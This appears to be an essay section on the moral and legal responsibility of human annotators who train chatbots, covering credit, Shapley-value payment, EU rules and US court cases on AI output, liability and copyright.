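Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that keep learning create a responsibility gap, in which people want to hold someone responsible but nobody meets the conditions. Löhr quotes his example of an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost, and the manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned. Critics such as Tigard and Köhler reply that such cases are accidents, so we should not expect to find a culprit. Löhr thinks this reply fails for chatbots, because we can't describe a conversation with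 one without mentioning statements and promises, and someone is always responsible for these. But a company can decide to take responsibility for a chatbot's statements and promises, or a court can make it do so, as one did with Air Canada.

Filling a gap in responsibility can also mean blaming the wrong person. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. The human driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The easiest person to blame is whoever worked most directly with the machine. For a chatbot's answer, that could be an annotator, who has far less control over the answer than the driver had over the car.

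An annotator who clicks without reading the answers is easier to criticise, because they control whether they read them and know that a company will train a model on the result. If the employer allows too little time to read properly, it shares the fault. An annotator who deliberately marks the worse answer as better is more to blame, because they intend to damage the model. Even a small amount of deliberately false feedback can alter a model's behaviour, so being one annotator among many is a poor excuse. But they may not have foreseen the particular harm, and a company that failed to check its data would also be at fault.

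### Credit and payment

Annotators can deserve credit for an output just by doing good work, but they deserve blame only if they failed in some way. Suppose a physician writes a clear demonstration about choking, and an assistant trained on it gives similar advice that saves a life. The physician deserves some credit despite knowing nothing of that conversation. If a later medical finding showed the advice to be wrong, the physician would be excused for not having known. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper and 2022 InstructGPT paper thank annotators by name in their acknowledgements, which recognises their work without attributing the models' outputs to them.

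Some economists want people to be paid for their data as well. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued that technology companies treat data as capital when they should treat it as labor, which people can be paid for and bargain over collectively. Annotators already receive wages, so the proposal would matter to them mainly if it included payment for later use of their work. Users who supply prompts and ratings for free would gain a new source of income.

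Payment for later use needs a way to divide the money. Paying people for the difference that removing their data would make gives odd results. If 40 annotators reward a good habit and any ten would have been enough, each would earn nothing. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, imagines the contributors arriving in every possible order and pays each person their average contribution on arrival:

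$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of contributors, $S_i$ is the set of people who arrive before person $i$, and $v$ is the value of a model trained on a group's data. In the example, only the tenth person to arrive changes the model's value. Each of the 40 people is tenth in one out of every 40 orders, so each receives a fortieth of the money.

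Calculating influence exactly for real data could require a model for every possible group of annotators, and 40 people form about 1.1 trillion groups. Paying annotators by influence could also distort their work, because labels against the majority tend to have more influence and annotators could earn more by disagreeing. A higher hourly wage would be much simpler and would not reward unusual choices.

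### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. An annotator paid to judge answers does not fit that description. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document the training process and publish a summary of the training content. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will also have to manage annotation and labelling properly. They will need written agreements with suppliers of certain services and components, which may include the firms that recruit annotators.

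People harmed by an AI system can claim compensation for some kinds of harm under the revised Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act itself. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It would not cover a wasted trip to a closed museum, but it might cover an injury caused by wrong advice about a dose of medicine. The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so courts will have to decide how far it covers a chatbot's advice.

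The maker of a defective component, even an intangible one, can also be liable. A firm that sold a developer a bad set of labels might therefore face a claim if a court accepted that the labels had become part of the finished model. The firm could answer that labels are information and that the developer decided how to use them. A claim against an individual annotator would be weaker still, because they supplied judgements and did not make or sell the dataset.

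Data protection law protects the users whose chats annotators read. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that Project Lily's annotators see no usernames, but that the summary of a user's past chats sometimes indicates where that user may live. OpenAI says a filter first removes personal information, but acknowledges on its page about the filter that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

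In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation must inform people before it passes on their data. The duty depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them, so it applies even if the recipient cannot. Constantin concludes that OpenAI's duty arose when it collected the chats, regardless of what an annotator in North America could work out from them. The court was applying the data rules for EU institutions and did not consider chatbots, but those rules closely match the ones for companies, so the conclusion is reasonable. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users about human readers, but it pointed to a help page after the article was published. Anthropic says it uses human review only for users who have switched on a setting that allows it.

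### Harm and free speech in the United States

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT invented an accusation that he had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in the circumstances, having seen the company's warnings, would not have taken the output as fact. The court's reasoning resembles the view that nobody asserted anything, but it relied on how a reader would understand the text and needed no theory of the model's mind.

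*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had talked at length with a chatbot. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google, but no annotators. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the question about speech open. In California, the parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar suit against OpenAI in August 2025.

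Training on human feedback matters to authorship because it is evidence of human choice. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects AI output. They relied partly on users' right to receive information and partly on the choices that companies make in training. On the second argument, annotators resemble junior editors who apply a newspaper's policy. Peter Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that no person communicates through the output, since the people who train a model do not know what it will say in a given conversation.

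The case of answers A and B supports Salib's view for most sentences. When the assistant comments on crowds at the Rijksmuseum, no annotator or manager has chosen to say anything on the subject. The company's claim is stronger where its guidelines determined the answer, for example by telling annotators how an assistant should discuss abortion, because people at the company then chose a message and annotators passed it on. A court could therefore protect some outputs and not others.

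A company that claimed the output as its own speech would also take on legal risk. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content someone else provides, so a company can hardly rely on it for words it calls its own. The First Amendment would not remove all liability either, since newspapers are protected speakers and still have to pay for some false and damaging statements.

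### Rights in what annotators write

An annotator who writes a demonstration usually creates text that copyright can protect, but a click on the better of two answers probably contains no original expression to protect. In the United States, an employer owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs. Freelancers generally keep the copyright in their work unless they sign it away, so annotation contracts typically transfer all rights to the company. An annotator who has signed such a contract cannot object on copyright grounds if a model later repeats their demonstration word for word.

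Copyright does not protect style or layout in the abstract, so even an annotator who kept the copyright in a demonstration would have no claim over an answer that shares only its style or layout. The answer may have no copyright owner, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. A user who rewrites the Amsterdam list could own the parts they wrote, but an annotator who once preferred a different list wrote none of it.
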